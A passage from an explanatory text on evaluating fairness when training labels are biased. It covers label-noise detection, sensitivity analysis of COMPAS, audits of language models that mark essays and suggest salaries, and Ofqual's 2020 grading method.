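A developer who saw only the measured gap would think the model had become slightly fairer, even though the true gap had tripled. A likely reason is that a model can't match the women's outlines well when half follow one style and half another. Once most of them are too small, the model learns to draw small outlines, which match the records better even though they fit the faces less well.

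The measured gap can also be larger than the true gap. When the researchers enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7.

They also tried to find the bias without using the original outlines. Their method trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and counts where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. For men, the rate of suspected errors stayed around 3 percent. For women, it rose from 3.1 percent with no altered outlines to 15.0 percent when half were altered. This warning sign was weaker when all the women's outlines were too small, because the model had learned the error.

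The same method might detect teachers who sometimes mark group B down, but it would be much less useful if they always did. The method can also indicate bias where there is none. On photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The rates may have differed partly because the lesions were harder to outline on darker skin.

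### Reporting results for a range of possible bias

A developer who doesn't know how biased the labels are can calculate how much bias it would take to change her conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a version for yes-or-no labels.

Suppose the college tries a model that accepts 40 of group A's 50 qualified applicants. In group B, it accepts 24 of the 30 whom the records call qualified and 10 of the other 70. According to the records, it misses 20 percent of the qualified people in both groups. If the records overlook some qualified people in group B, the true figure for that group is:

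share missed = (6 + overlooked people the model rejects) ÷ (30 + all overlooked people)

The developer doesn't know who the overlooked people are, so she calculates the best and the worst case. In the best case, as many of them as possible are among the 10 extra people the model accepts. In the worst case, the model rejects them all.

| Qualified people overlooked in group B | Share missed, best case | Share missed, worst case |
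|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 15% | 40% |
| 20 | 32% | 52% |

If the records overlooked 13 or more of the 100 applicants, even the best case is above 20 percent, so the model must be missing a larger share of group B than of group A, and its apparent equality is false. With fewer, the result depends on which applicants were overlooked. She can report this threshold and let readers judge how likely it is that the records overlooked that many.

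Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that it was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were later arrested at similar rates. But arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. American surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

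The researchers asked what share of white defendants would need to have reoffended undetected for the calibration result to fail. For simplicity, they assumed the records for Black defendants were correct. If 4 percent of white defendants had reoffended undetected, COMPAS might fail the calibration test, depending on which defendants they were. At 7 percent, it would fail in every case.

The analysis can also weaken a finding of unfairness. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk from white offenders. The apparent overestimate could disappear if 6.9 percent of the white offenders who committed new crimes had escaped arrest.

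The method's main drawback is that its ranges can be too wide to be useful. In the COMPAS data, the chance that the program ranked a white reoffender above a white non-reoffender was about 69 percent. If 12 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 51 percent, barely better than chance, to 84 percent. A developer can narrow the range by assuming more about who the hidden cases are, but the narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces these bounds with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

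### Judging a small sample again

Evidence can narrow the range more safely than assumptions can. Suppose the college has a larger file with the same proportions, and the developer asks independent judges to reassess 100 randomly chosen members of group B who were recorded as unqualified. Since 20 in every 70 such people are really qualified, the judges will find about 29 qualified people, with a margin of error of about 9 either way. This means that between 14 and 26 of every 100 applicants in group B are qualified but recorded as unqualified. The whole range is above 13, so she can conclude that the model misses more of group B's qualified people than group A's, provided the records for group A are right. She can also look up how many of the 29 the model rejected, so she no longer needs the best and worst cases.

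*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a team at Facebook, describes how to use such a sample to test the people who supply the labels. In its example, labellers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying, and an expert in the written rule also judges some of the same posts. The paper advises against simply comparing labellers' error rates between groups. Almost anyone can see that "Happy birthday!" is not bullying, so a group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low error rate however the labellers treat its doubtful posts.

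They use signal detection theory instead, a model of decisions from psychology. It assumes that a labeller forms an impression of each item and says yes if the impression is strong enough. From the two kinds of error, a developer can calculate how high the labeller sets the bar and how well the labeller tells the two kinds of item apart:

bar = z(1 − share of bad items accepted)

separation = bar − z(share of good items rejected)

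Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The example below uses invented figures for teachers who pass or fail essays.

| | Good essays failed | Poor essays passed | Bar | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% | 16% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 31% | 7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Group C | 31% | 31% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The teachers distinguish good essays from poor ones equally well in groups A and B, but they demand more of group B. If half the essays in each group deserve to pass, the teachers act as though failing a good essay from group B were less than half as bad as passing a poor one. For group C, they treat the two mistakes as equally bad but make both more often.

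Bakalar and colleagues admit that their method can't explain a result like group C's. The essays may be harder to judge, or the teachers may rush because they care less about grading them accurately. The method also treats the expert's decision as the truth. An expert who shares the labellers' prejudice will agree with their mistakes, and one who applies an unfair rule correctly will find nothing wrong.

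### Learning how labellers make mistakes

If several people label each item, a developer can learn something about their errors without appointing an expert. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, published in April, adapt a model that survey researchers use for people's answers:

recorded label = true label + item effect + labeller effect + occasion effect

For example, an essay that deserves 70 might lose 2 marks because its argument is hard to follow, 4 because the marker is always strict, and 1 because she is tired that day, leaving a recorded mark of 63. These causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions may help when essays are hard to follow, training may help when markers are strict, and averaging several marks reduces the effect of a bad day.

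The researchers also allow for tasks where the true label differs between people, such as deciding whether a joke is offensive, so people who disagree are not necessarily mistaken. They applied their model to a dataset of several people's judgements about how pairs of sentences relate, and found evidence that items, labellers and occasions all affected the labels.

A model of this kind learns from differences between labellers. If one marker takes 5 points off group B's essays and the others don't, her marks will stand out. If every marker takes off 5 points, the model can't tell their shared prejudice from a real difference in quality, because the marks would look the same either way.

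Another approach is to ask people for comparisons instead of scores. A marker may struggle to decide whether an essay deserves 62 or 66 but easily see that it is better than the next one. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Comparative Separation* that a developer can test a yes-or-no model for equalized odds using only such comparisons.

The test uses pairs of one qualified and one unqualified person. The model gets a pair right if it accepts the first and rejects the second, so:

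chance of getting a pair right = share of qualified people accepted × share of unqualified people rejected

Suppose a model rejects 90 percent of unqualified people in both groups but accepts 80 percent of qualified people in group A and 60 percent in group B. If we pair each qualified person with each unqualified person, the model judges both correctly in 72 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.9) when the qualified person is from group A, and in 54 percent when that person is from group B. Equalized odds holds only if this percentage is the same whichever groups the two people come from.

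The test needs twice as many pairs as an ordinary test needs labels. Xi and colleagues think this is worthwhile because people find comparisons easier and make them more consistently. But a marker who dislikes group B's dialect can prefer group A's essay in every pair, so comparisons need the same precautions as marks.

### Adding bias on purpose

Researchers can also test a correction method by adding a known bias to the data, as Isley and colleagues did with admission scores. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) compares correction methods this way at different levels of label error, because existing datasets cover few kinds of label error and nobody knows how much error they contain.

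Such experiments show how a method responds to the bias the researchers added. A method that corrects labels changed at random may fail when teachers mark down only the best essays, so a developer should add the kinds of bias she has reason to suspect in her own data.

### The Adult dataset

For years, researchers tested fairness methods mainly on a dataset called Adult, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). It describes 48,842 Americans from a 1994 census survey and labels each by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

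"Retiring Adult" shows that the $50,000 income cut-off in the Adult dataset has a large effect on the results. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and about 24 percent of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women did. Guessing that someone in either group earned less than that is usually right, so a standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4 percent) and women (92.7 percent) than overall (85 percent).

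Ding and colleagues recovered people's actual incomes from the original survey and varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. At each level they tried three ways of making a model predict high incomes equally often in different groups: changing the data before training, constraining the model during training, and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Making the rates equal reduced accuracy significantly more with the cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. When the model was constrained during training, raising the cut-off also moved its predictions further from equal opportunity. If a paper reports that a method makes predictions on Adult fair with little loss of accuracy, that result may therefore depend partly on the cut-off.

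The researchers built larger replacement datasets from more recent census surveys. On these, the effect of a fairness method varied greatly between American states, and when a model trained in one state was tested in another, its fairness changed unpredictably.

Neither the new cut-offs nor the new data solve the problem with the college's records. The surveys show what people earned, not what their work was worth. Researchers can use such data to study how a method changes predictions, but they need other evidence to show that the new predictions are closer to fair pay.

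### How often examiners agree

Researchers usually judge a program that marks essays by how closely it agrees with human markers, who don't always agree with one another. In England, exam boards monitor examiners' consistency by mixing answers that senior examiners have already marked into their on-screen work. The examiners don't know which answers these are. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the exams regulator Ofqual, analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all from such checks.

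A candidate's estimated chance of receiving the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced was 96 percent in one maths qualification and 52 percent in one that combined English language and literature. In every qualification, the estimated chance of getting that grade or one next to it was above 95 percent.

Small differences in marks matter most near a grade boundary. Suppose boundaries are 10 marks apart and examiners' totals vary around the senior examiners' total with a standard deviation of 4. A candidate will receive the senior examiners' grade about 79 percent of the time if the senior examiners' total is in the middle of a grade, but only about half the time if it is exactly on a boundary.

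Two examiners can have good reasons for giving an essay different marks, so the 52 percent figure doesn't mean that nearly half the grades were wrong. Rhead and colleagues say that the percentages would be higher if they could count every legitimate mark. In a later reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual still relied on its consistency research to describe marking as generally good. But these figures measure agreement with senior examiners, so marks that reflected a prejudice the senior examiners shared would count as consistent.

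### How well language models agree with markers

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared the marks of three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) with the official marks for 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models marked the work in March 2026 without seeing any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the rest.

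Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between the models' marks and the official ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. The best results were 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. At Cambridge, the strongest single model's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the official ones. Published correlations between two human markers of similar work range from 0.47 to 0.93, so that model was within the human range. At the other two universities, correlations were close to the bottom of that range or below it.

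All three models bunched their marks in the middle. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Averaged across the models, assignments that humans had marked below 50 received nearly 12 points more than the humans gave them, and those with a First, the top class of degree, received about 12 fewer. Telling the models to avoid this did not help. Stretching their marks afterwards restored the spread but also enlarged their other mistakes.

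Research from 2025 found similar results. According to a review by Corsi and colleagues, Wetzler and colleagues found that a language model graded weak psychology essays more leniently than instructors did and strong ones more harshly. In another study, by Gaggioli and colleagues, agreement with instructors' marks was sometimes too weak to distinguish from chance.

Asking several models for a second opinion is less useful than it sounds because their errors are correlated. All three erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent that Corsi and colleagues would expect from independent errors. The models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

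### What agreement can show about fairness

Very high agreement can hide a large bias. Suppose two groups of equal size know the subject equally well, and marks within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a marker judges every essay perfectly but takes 6 points off everyone in group B, their marks will have a correlation of 0.96 with an unbiased marker's. That is higher than the best published figure for two human markers in Corsi and colleagues' comparison.

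Low agreement with the answer key doesn't prove unfairness either. At the invented school where teachers' marks averaged 72 for group A and 62 for group B, blind marks averaged 70 and 66. If a program reproduced the blind marks exactly, a developer who used the teachers' marks as the answer key would conclude that it underrated group A by 2 points and overrated group B by 4. The developer would report a 6-point bias in favour of group B, and adjusting the program to remove it would restore the teachers' prejudice.

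Bunched marks can also make a program seem to favour the lower-scoring group, as happened with the teacher who moved every script towards 65. The bunching actually harms the best students in both groups, who get much less credit than they earned.

Scoring programs may also treat groups differently. The education magazine Tes cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. Corsi and colleagues found that measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the average marks of three models, but only 11.1 percent in human marks. Averaging removes some of the models' random variation, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was nearly as large for each model alone. The models tended to give higher marks to writing with more complex sentences, while human marks had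 no detectable link to sentence complexity.

Since vocabulary and style vary with a student's first language and schooling, rewarding them could disadvantage some groups. The study did not compare marks by group, so it doesn't show whether this happened. It also can't show that the human marks were right, because each assignment had only one official mark.

A program's agreement with human marks is better evidence of fairness when the human marks are blind and several markers with different backgrounds have judged each essay. A school could then subtract each essay's average blind mark from the program's mark and compare that difference across groups of students, separately for weak, average and strong essays. It would need to use its own students' work, since results from one university didn't carry over to another in Corsi and colleagues' study. It would also need to repeat the comparison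 whenever the supplier changes the model.

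## Auditing language models that suggest salaries

An employer that wants software to suggest salaries can now ask a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT instead of training a model on its own payroll. Job applicants can also ask it what salary to request. The makers of these models train them on enormous collections of text, then on people's ratings of their answers. The text probably includes salary tables, job advertisements, articles about the pay gap and opinions about what women want from work. But a developer who buys access to such a model has no salary column to check, reweight or replace, so she can only ask the model questions and compare the answers.

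Auditors usually run a paired test, using prompts that differ only in a cue to gender. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they have to run each prompt many times. The Next Web (2025) reported one example in which ChatGPT's o3 model told a female applicant to ask for $280,000 and a male applicant with the same profile to ask for $400,000. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell how much of that difference came from gender and how much from chance.

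### Salary targets for identical candidates

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 separate queries to language models in two studies. The first study used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, modelled on what experienced professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each request included the candidate's gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). The models recommended higher salaries for men in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408 (95 percent confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

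For the second study, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. Only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender, and all the names were stereotypically white. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 other terms the candidate could negotiate.

All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, which is a more reliable finding than the average gap of $5,820. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the average because it depends so much on how the models are weighted. With equal weights, leaving out Claude cuts it to about $2,500. The average also doesn't show the gap an applicant would face, since applicants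 usually ask only one model.

The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues see this as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. But a wider range may only reflect a higher target, if a model sets its range as a percentage of the target.

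### Different terms for women and men

In the first study, standard benefits such as health insurance appeared about equally often in advice to women and men, but less standard ones did not. Advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 percent of the mentions of stock options.

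The rankings in the second study followed the same pattern:

| Term | Odds of a higher ranking for women, relative to men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

If a model put remote work in the top half of the list for 50 percent of men, odds 2.32 times as high for women would mean doing so for about 70 percent of them. Ten of the 25 terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Because the list is fixed, moving remote work up pushes other terms down, so these 24 findings are not independent.

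The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.86.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are answering the possible defence that women care more about flexible work on average, so the models were personalising their advice sensibly. An adviser who needs to know whether an applicant wants parental leave can ask her. Born and colleagues also cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once people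 saw what those terms cost them in later pay. The defence also explains the rankings better than the salary targets. Many women may prefer flexible hours, but few would prefer less money for the same work, and the prompts gave no sign that the candidate wanted to trade pay for flexibility.

### Earlier models and other cues

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver, in five fields including law and medicine. Each prompt began with a statement such as "I am a migrant", and the researchers collected 30 answers for each combination. They compared the salaries suggested for people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types, and 111 of the 400 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about 20. Where there were differences,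 the suggested salaries were often lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates.

They also combined the characteristics with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. A "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This case is deliberately extreme, and few people would mention all three details in one question. But an assistant that has access to earlier conversations may already have these details.

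When the same models answered exam questions in the role of these different people, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy, so a developer who tested only the models' general knowledge would have found almost no sign of bias.

In April 2026, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo reported in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* an audit that gave opposite results for hiring and pay. They gave models 120 real résumés under different names and asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what total pay to offer. The models were about 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the largest in any field was 11 cents, for consultants. The researchers asked each question separately, so the models weren't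 offsetting job offers with lower salaries. An employer that audited only the hiring answers would have concluded that the models favoured women.

Job applications contain cues other than names and pronouns. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also varied the words that describe a candidate. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. A woman might be described as "empathetic" and a "people manager", while the matching man was "decisive" and a "technical lead". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

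A follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models tested the two kinds of cue separately. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three models when the descriptions stayed the same. Male-coded descriptions raised it by 1.0 to 2.5 percent in all four when the name stayed the same. Removing names from applications could therefore leave much of the gap in place. Some of the description effect may not be bias, however, since a firm might pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

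### Forecasting an offer and advising on one

These audits used different questions, and the right answer may depend on who is asking. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary to name for the same new Google employee, writing one prompt as the employee and another as the hiring manager. On average, the suggested figure was $4,321 to $22,907 higher for the employee's prompt, depending on the version, which is reasonable because the two sides want different things. In the employee's prompt, the figure was $783 to $1,324 higher for "he/him" than for "she/her". In the hiring manager's prompt, no version showed a significant difference between "he" and "she".

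Suppose employers in a city offer, on average, 100,000 to men for a job and 96,000 to equally qualified women. If a woman asks what she is likely to be offered, 96,000 is the accurate answer, whatever explains the gap, and 100,000 would mislead her.

That forecast doesn't determine what she should ask for. If employers give men what they ask for but give women 4 percent less, she has to ask for about 104,200 to get 100,000. An accurate forecast of discrimination is then a reason to advise her to ask for more than a man would.

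An adviser may also have a reason to tell a woman to ask for less, since Geiger and colleagues note that women often face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively. Suppose anyone can get 100,000 by asking for it, while a request for 105,000 succeeds for 70 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and the rest get 95,000. Asking for 105,000 would then get men 102,000 on average and women 99,000. An adviser who cared only about average pay would tell a man to ask for 105,000 and a woman to ask for 100,000. This could be good advice, but it requires evidence about how employers react. The adviser should also explain the reason to the woman, because she may prefer to take the risk and can't make that choice if she is given only a lower number. If many women follow the advice, future salary records will also show them earning less, which will seem to confirm the forecast.

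| Question | May the answer depend on gender? | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| What will this employer offer me? | Yes, if real offers do | Recorded offers |
| What should I ask for? | Only for a reason the adviser can state and support | The advice to an identical man, and the results of real negotiations |
| What should we offer her? | No | What the firm pays others for equal work |

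Salary forecasts are the easiest to check. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, 11 models estimated pay for jobs from American H-1B visa applications without seeing the wage the employer had reported. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10 percent. An auditor can use the reported wages to check whether employers pay that much more for AI-related jobs. Geiger and colleagues argue that there is no objectively correct answer for advice on how hard to bargain.

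Equal salaries for men and women can be an error when a model is meant to forecast or describe actual pay. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented workers in 41 occupations and gave them salaries. The median gap between men and women in the same occupation was $0, while official American figures showed about $7,000. The invented salaries would pass a test for equal treatment, but they describe American pay inaccurately.

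Keita and colleagues asked their models to estimate a salary, which is closer to a forecast than to advice. In a forecast, a gap of 1 to 3 percent is not necessarily an error. But an employer who uses the estimate to set a woman's pay is treating it as advice, and the gap then leads to unequal pay.

### Where the gap comes from

A paired test can show that gender changed the answer but not why. A model may have learned the gap from salary figures, or from stories and advice columns in which men earn money and women look after children. It may also have picked up the gap later, if the people who rated its answers preferred advice that matched these roles. Instructions that a company adds to every conversation, or the way the software picks among possible answers, could contribute too. Born and colleagues say their design can't distinguish these explanations. The match with public ratings doesn't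 help much, because salary records, advice columns and the ratings all reflect the same division of labour.

Removing biased salary figures from the training text would do little if the gap came from people's ratings of the answers. To find the cause, a laboratory could retrain the model on changed data or compare saved versions from before and after the later training, but a firm that only buys access to the model can do neither.

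### Whether applicants follow the advice

None of these audits followed people into a negotiation. Born and colleagues cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation influenced how they bargained and what they got. Almost all the German firms in Caldwell, Haegele and Heining's survey asked applicants what they expected to earn, so applicants could bring a chatbot's number directly into the process that sets their pay.

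But people don't always act on advice that impresses them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is weak evidence about salaries, because many people already have views about giving to charity, while someone who asks what salary to request often has no figure in mind.

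Applicants also can't easily notice the problem. An employer can compare what it pays men and women, but an applicant sees only the advice she receives, and a target of $120,000 looks reasonable if she doesn't know that the same model would have suggested $125,000 to a man.

### Attempts to remove the gap

Gerszberg and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, instructing the model to be fair, by adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt. Separately, they asked the models for reasons. Neither change reduced bias consistently, and the 11-cent gap for consultants occurred with the diversity statement in place. Asking for reasons also made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

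Their measure of bias may have hidden some improvement. It is one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With thousands of answers, gaps of 3 percent and 1 percent can both score close to the maximum, so a prompt that removed most of a gap could still look like a failure.

Keita and colleagues prompted language models to act as a senior expert who had received fairness training and used standard methods for setting pay. Compared with the role of an ordinary recruiter, this role significantly narrowed the gender gap in seven of 15 comparisons and widened it in two, both for Llama. These changes ranged from $250 to $1,004. Telling the models to consider the entire profile significantly changed only GPT-3.5's gap, which shrank by $321. The expert role had a larger effect on the pay suggested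 for everyone, moving the average estimate by 3.6 to 9.4 percent in four of the five models.

A developer can also leave gender out of the prompt, so that otherwise identical men and women get the same advice. But in Geiger and colleagues' tests of four versions of ChatGPT, employees who gave no pronouns received lower figures on average than those who wrote "she/her". The difference ranged from $326 to $2,356 across the versions, although the two smallest differences did not meet the researchers' strict test of significance. These results suggest that hiding gender would have closed the gap by lowering both men's and women's figures. Hiding gender would also fail if the assistant had stored the user's gender or could infer it from a résumé.

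A developer could also average the answers for male and female versions of each candidate, as Isley and colleagues did with admission scores. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that would raise women's targets by about $8,000 and lower men's by the same amount. Men and women would then get the same advice, but there is no evidence that the midpoint is a good salary to ask for. Numbers produced this way deserve little trust even when they are equal, because three of the four ChatGPT versions recommended more for a graduate of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, than for someone who named no university.

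Geiger and colleagues therefore advise job seekers to get a figure from another source, such as a company's pay scale or a salary-sharing site, and to use the model only to draft an email or script. A developer could build her product the same way, taking the salary from a published range. She would still have to check the script, because it might include a request for parental leave if the user is a woman and for shares if the user is a man.

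### The models the audits covered

| Audit | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Born and colleagues, second study | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus |
| Geiger and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
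| Gerszberg and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Llama 2, Mistral 7B |

Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, including those in the two audits published in April and November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than any in the table, and there seems to be no published audit of the salaries those models suggest. Among the four models that Born and colleagues tested together, the largest gap was ten times the smallest, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor.

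She can run the test herself. The gaps in Born and colleagues' second study ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. She would need about 800 answers for each gender to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smallest gap, and about 50 for the largest. She should spread them over many different candidates and jobs, because 800 answers about one marketing manager are weak evidence of what the model would suggest to a nurse.

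## Choosing between two flawed records: England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. About 275,000 students had been preparing for A levels, the subject exams that universities use to choose applicants, and 951,000 for GCSEs, which most people take at 16. They still needed grades by August. Ofqual, the exams regulator, could use teachers' estimates of what each student would have achieved and each school's results from earlier years. Both records were bound to be wrong for many students, and there were no exam scripts to check them against.

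### What teachers and past results could tell Ofqual

For each subject, schools submitted the grade each student would most likely have got if the exams had gone ahead, along with a ranking of their students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) justifies asking for both by citing earlier research, in which about half of teachers' estimated grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. But the estimates had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 with students' real grades, so teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting their grades.

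The estimates for 2020 were high too:

| Share of A-level entries | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results, 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| Ofqual's calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had estimated how a student would do on a good day. Even an honest teacher could have produced inflated totals, because Ofqual had asked for each student's most likely grade. Suppose each of ten students has a 60 percent chance of a B and a 40 percent chance of a C. Each student's most likely grade is a B, so the teacher writes down ten Bs, although only about six would have got one.

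Some schools gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point, or adjusted the teachers' grades to fit them, while others did not. Universities could have allowed for generous grading if all schools had been equally generous. Because they were not, students at a cautious school would have lost university places to equally good students at a generous one.

Unlike teachers' grades, past results reflected the same national standard at every school, but they contained no information about anyone in the class of 2020. Ofqual therefore used teachers' rankings to order the students and each school's past results to determine how many received each grade. In its public consultation, 54 percent of respondents agreed with giving more weight to the statistics than to teachers' grades.

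### How Ofqual calculated a grade

For an A-level class of ordinary size, the method had five steps:

1. Add up the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national figures to predict how those earlier students should have done, given their GCSE results, and make the same prediction for this year's students.
3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
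4. Go down the teachers' ranking and hand out grades in the resulting proportions.
5. Give each student a notional mark, and move the grade boundaries so that the national totals come out close to a national prediction.

The third step uses this formula:

expected share = past share + m × (prediction for this year − prediction for earlier years)

Each share is the proportion of students with a given grade or above. The number m is the proportion of students whose GCSE results are on file, taken from whichever period has the lower proportion. In Ofqual's example, 42.7 percent of a school's earlier students got a B or above. The predicted share was 38.3 percent for those students and 43.7 percent for the 2020 students, a difference of 5.4 points, and m was 0.89. The expected share is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5 percent, which rounds to 17 of the 35 students.

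The student ranked last in that example gets a U, a fail, largely because 4 of the school's 89 earlier students had failed. She would get a U even if her teacher had expected her to pass, because none of the five steps uses the teachers' own grades.

### A strong student at a school with weak results

Suppose Amira is the best of 20 history students at a school where none of the last 60 got an A*. Her teacher ranks her first and gives her an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of A-level students nationally. Earlier classes were similar to hers, except that they had a student from the fifth tenth in her place.

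In Ofqual's example of the national figures, 36.1 percent of students in the top decile get an A*, compared with 0.5 percent in the fifth decile. Amira is one of 20 students, so she raises the expected share of A* grades by (36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 20 = 1.8 percentage points.

| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier students | 0% | 5% | 25% | 65% |
| Change because of Amira | +1.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
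| Expected this year | 1.8% | 8.6% | 28.4% | 67.0% |
| Expected number out of 20 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| Students who get the grade | 0 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

The expected number of A* grades rounds down to zero, so Amira gets an A unless the last step lowers the A* boundary far enough. But her GCSE results raise the school's expected number of A grades from 1 to 1.7, so the classmate ranked second also gets an A.

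If Amira had come first at a school where a fifth of earlier students got an A*, she would have got one too. Ofqual had considered giving credit to schools whose results were improving, but found that trends rarely lasted. Only 0.8 percent of schools had beaten the national average change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to predict improvement in general, but it meant that students at schools that really had improved got no credit for it.

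### The exception for small classes

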